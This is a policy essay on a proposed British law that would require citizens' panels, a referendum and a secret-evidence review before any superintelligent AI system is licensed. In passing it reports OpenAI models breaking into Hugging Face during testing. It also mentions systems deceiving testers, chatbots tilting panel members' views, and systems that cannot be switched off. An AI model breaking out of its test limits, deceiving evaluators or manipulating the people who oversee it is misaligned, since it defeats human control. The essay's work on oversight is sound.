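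The trigger for automated research is meant to catch sudden progress. Casar says his bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input. ControlAI's draft would prohibit AI systems from doing a substantial part of AI research unless a person has approved the goals and methods before each main stage. Human approval can easily become a formality, for example if one engineer approves hundreds of plans a day, so inspectors would have to check whether the people who approve the plans understand them.

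All three triggers apply before release. OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A law that required approval only for deployment would have had no effect on that incident.

### The question, the panels and the referendum

Politicians can interpret a vague question as they like, as they did after Mongolia's polls. They can also treat a vote on one subject as evidence about another. In a speech calling for a ban on superintelligence, Sanders said that 46 of 47 communities had voted to limit or pause the construction of data centres, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. Landes counts about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 and says voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills,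 noise and local infrastructure, so the votes are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence. Clause 2 therefore names one company, one system and one end date.

A yes-or-no question doesn't show the reasons for a refusal, so the panels should also answer a few questions that don't count towards the result, such as which risk worried them most and which additional condition would have changed their vote. The company would then know what to change before applying again.

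The regulator would have to exclude people who work for AI companies or directly own many of their shares. It could not sensibly exclude everyone whose pension fund holds such shares, because that would remove much of the population. The 60 per cent threshold is a political choice. It applies to all members, so abstentions would count against approval.

The referendum rule in clause 5 comes from Scotland's 1979 vote on devolution, when 51.6 per cent of those voting said yes but the proposal failed because they made up less than 40 per cent of the electorate. Mongolia instead requires more than half of registered voters to take part, so opponents can defeat a proposal by boycotting the vote. If 45 per cent of the electorate supports a proposal, 15 per cent opposes it and all of them vote, turnout is 60 per cent and the proposal passes. If the opponents stay at home, turnout falls to 45 per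 cent and the result is invalid. Under clause 5 the proposal would pass in both cases.

### Confidential evidence

The panels can't judge an application properly using only what the company would willingly publish. They may need to know how often the system deceived its testers, how it could help someone make a weapon, or what the intelligence services believe about a foreign competitor. Companies would object to disclosing trade secrets, and publishing some of the other evidence would be dangerous. If all 1,000 panel members saw this material, someone would probably leak it.

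Clause 6 is modeled on the use of special advocates in British courts, who can examine secret evidence on behalf of a person who isn't allowed to see it. Twelve panel members, drawn by lot, would read the documents in a secure room with the help of independent technical advisers. They would not repeat the details to the other members, but would report whether the public summary left out anything that could change a reasonable person's vote.

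The security services would want to vet these 12 people. Vetting gives the government a way to remove members it dislikes, so the regulator should publish the number of refusals and let anyone refused appeal to a judge. The government also should not decide alone what is secret. The Mongolian procedure law, published by the Parliament of Mongolia, requires the sponsor of an amendment that concerns national security to obtain the National Security Council's opinion. A British law could require a similar opinion but let a judge decide what the 12 members may see.

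A company might still withhold evidence from everyone. The law could provide that a safety claim doesn't count unless the 12 members have seen the evidence for it, and punish false statements to them. ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to give regulators false or misleading information in order to conceal something, punishable by up to two years in prison. The draft also restricts the use of information from computing providers to tasks under the act and criminal investigations, so the act would have to list informing the panels as one of those tasks.

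This procedure leaves most panel members relying on the word of 12 others. That is a weakness, but unlike the company's staff, the 12 have no career or investment at stake.

### Deadlines, penalties and courts

The ten months give the panels time to study a difficult subject and voters time to read the panels' reasons. Paying 1,000 members £150 a day for eight days would cost £1.2 million, a small fraction of the cost of training an advanced model. The applicant should pay this into a fund outside the minister's control. Otherwise, a British government could block any application, or rush one through, by controlling the budget. Oregon's panels, for example, depend on money that the legislature can withhold.

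The Mongolian procedure law forbids constitutional amendments during a state of emergency or war. A British law should likewise prohibit approvals in an emergency, when a government could cite a rival country's progress to demand a quick decision in favor. Mongolia also forbids amendments in the six months before an ordinary parliamentary election. Britain can't copy this exactly because its governments may call elections early, but it could suspend the procedure once an election is called.

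The penalties have to outweigh an enormous possible profit. ControlAI's draft allows life imprisonment for individuals and fines for companies of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £20 billion would face a fine of up to £2 billion, which its directors might consider a reasonable price for a system worth hundreds of billions. Daily fines, limited to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, would add only up to £1 billion for each year of defiance.

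Forfeiture is a better deterrent because it takes away what the company wanted. ControlAI's draft requires courts to order the destruction of the model, its copies and its training data after a conviction. The American bill goes further with a "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. This threat might be less credible against a company that hospitals and government departments depend on.

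Under clause 10, a court could check that the draw was random, that each side had chosen the same number of experts and that officials had counted the votes correctly. It could order a new deliberation but could not grant the licence itself. People would have to raise any complaints about the draw or briefing papers before the panels voted. The deadlines in clause 7 should pause during a court case, because opponents could otherwise defeat an application by suing until its time ran out.

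### If scientists have to agree first

The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes scientific consensus on safety a condition separate from public buy-in. If the law required that consensus first, no citizens' panel would meet until a scientific board had certified that the proposed system would be safe and controllable. The prohibition might then last for many years without a citizens' vote.

The difficulty of obtaining a certificate would depend largely on how the law defined consensus. If the board had 60 members and 90 per cent had to agree, seven members could block a certificate. A simple majority would be easier to reach but would hardly be a broad consensus. The people who appointed the board would have as much influence as those who wrote the citizens' question. They would also struggle to find enough experts with no financial ties to AI companies.

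Because the certificate would make safety seem settled, the panels would also spend more time on jobs, the power of the company that owned the system, and whether people want such a system at all. That is a better use of their time than trying to settle a technical dispute. But "scientists say it is safe" would be a powerful slogan for the company, and members who still had doubts might feel foolish for voting no.

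The certificate should therefore explain its conclusions in a form the panels can question. ControlAI's draft contains a useful model. Before prescribing precautions for developers, a minister must give Parliament a statement that describes the threats, explains how each precaution would reduce them and gives the supporting evidence. The minister must review the statement at least every six months.

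A citizens' panel could set the highest acceptable chance of disaster before the board began its work, because that choice is not purely scientific. The board would then judge whether the system met that standard, and the full procedure would follow. This would add several months but would prevent the board from choosing its own standard.

### Avoidance, speed and persuasion

Better drafting can reduce avoidance, the first difficulty, as long as the developer stays in the country. A company could divide one large training run into several small ones, each below the limit, or buy computing power through subsidiaries. To address this, the limit can apply to the total computing power used for a model and its earlier versions. ControlAI's draft also requires designated computing providers to record who buys from them, how much and for what purpose, and requires every provider to report suspected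 offences. A large training run needs so many chips that it would be difficult to hide from all the providers.

A wider trigger is harder to avoid but covers more work that is useful. In ControlAI's draft, for example, a material improvement in a model's ability to attack computer systems creates a presumption of substantial risk. Security companies may want that ability so they can find weaknesses before criminals do. The regulator would need a quick way to exempt such work, and companies would try to misuse the exemption.

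AI might also advance faster than a panel can meet. In November 2026, Common Dreams reported that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. The procedure in the draft takes ten months, but clause 7 forbids the company from carrying on in the meantime, so delay would cost the company money without exposing the public to the system.

The evidence could still go out of date, so the company should have to freeze the system it submitted for assessment. Otherwise, the panels would be voting on a system that no longer existed. The government could also choose panel members a year in advance and teach them the basics. This might save two months, but it would give companies a year to find out who the members were.

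Passing the law would probably cause the greatest delay. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed stopping the training of new frontier models immediately, negotiating a deal with China and then deliberating broadly. A statute could follow the same order, with the prohibition starting on the first day and the lottery, council and tests coming later.

Interested parties can influence a panel by offering expert witnesses, paying for research and advertising in members' home towns. AI adds a cheaper method, because one chatbot can argue with every member separately and at any hour. ControlAI's draft treats the ability to manipulate people as one sign of approaching superintelligence, so the systems that panels assess may be unusually good at it.

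Panel members who hear opposing witnesses for several weekends may be hard to sway, but they could also consult a chatbot at home, where nobody would challenge its answers. A member might well ask the applicant's own chatbot whether superintelligence is dangerous. A slight bias in the model's training could be enough to tilt the answer in the company's favor, even if the company never instructed the chatbot to do so.

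The law could keep members' names secret until after the vote, ban the applicant's AI systems from discussing the application and give members a research service staffed by people. Separate briefing teams for the five panels would help expose slanted evidence. These safeguards would be imperfect because members would go home between meetings and nobody could monitor all their conversations.

The referendum is even harder to protect. A regulator can give 1,000 people good evidence and some privacy, but it can't do that for tens of millions of voters. The referendum gives everyone a say, but it also exposes far more people to persuasion by an AI system. Requiring approval at both stages helps, because a campaign would have to win over the panels as well as the electorate.

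### Companies and risks that cross borders

A British statute cannot stop a company from building superintelligence in another country. Britain could prosecute its own citizens for taking part and forbid the sale of the resulting system in Britain, but a foreign company with no British staff or customers would face little risk of penalty. An American law would cover more of the leading developers, but it would be similarly limited against companies in China.

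One country's law can slow development and make an international agreement easier to reach, because other governments can see that the country is bound by the rules it proposes. Sobel's bill would oblige the British government to seek a global ban, and the American bill would make international agreements and export controls part of US policy. Restricting development in other countries would require a treaty, with a way to verify compliance.

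Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would threaten every country, including the one where it was built. The United Kingdom has less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so even a unanimous British vote to authorize one would leave more than 99 per cent of the people at risk without a vote.

British citizens can legitimately refuse a project on their own behalf, since refusing exposes nobody abroad to a new danger, but they can't accept the risk for everyone else. The draft could therefore delay any approval until an international agreement allowed the project. In the meantime, Britain could invite other countries to hold panels on the same application and require its own panels to hear the foreign panels' conclusions.

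The Espoo Convention of 1991 offers a modest precedent from environmental law. It requires a country planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border to notify and consult the affected countries, but not to get their permission. Consultation alone seems too weak for superintelligence, but giving every country a veto would let a single government block a project the rest of the world wanted, or sell its consent.

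A global citizens' assembly could show what people in different countries would accept. Patel and Wilson report that Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu were among the supporters of a permanent assembly launched in New York in September 2024, and that its organisers planned to begin discussing AI in early 2026. The assembly's conclusions would be binding only if governments agreed by treaty to follow them.

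### A mistaken yes

Constitutional amendments can do great harm, but a later parliament can usually reverse them. Mongolia, for example, limited the number of ministers who could sit in parliament in 2019 and removed the limit in 2022. A mistaken approval of superintelligence, by contrast, might be permanent. Clause 8 lets the approval expire, but expiry has no effect on a system that its makers can no longer switch off, or on stolen copies.

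Careful drafting can make a mistaken authorization less likely, but it can't rule one out. The draft reduces the risk by requiring a large majority on the panels, a referendum, and a prohibition that continues if the procedure fails. A law could also raise limits gradually, an idea TechRadar attributes to OpenAI, and require a new vote before each step. But ten steps that each carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster would together carry a chance of almost 10 per cent. An international agreement could keep other countries from making the same mistake, but it could not reverse a mistake already made.

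Supporters of faster development reply that wrongly refusing approval can also do irreversible harm. They expect superintelligent systems to help cure diseases, and people who die while a panel deliberates will not benefit from a cure that arrives two years later. This is a serious loss, and the panels should hear evidence about it. How much weight it deserves depends on the chance of disaster. If a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as going ahead now would do good, approval would make sense only if the chance of disaster were below about one in 1,000. Nobody has reliable figures for either side of that comparison, and panel members would disagree about them even after hearing the same evidence. If a panel wrongly votes no, another panel can approve the next application.
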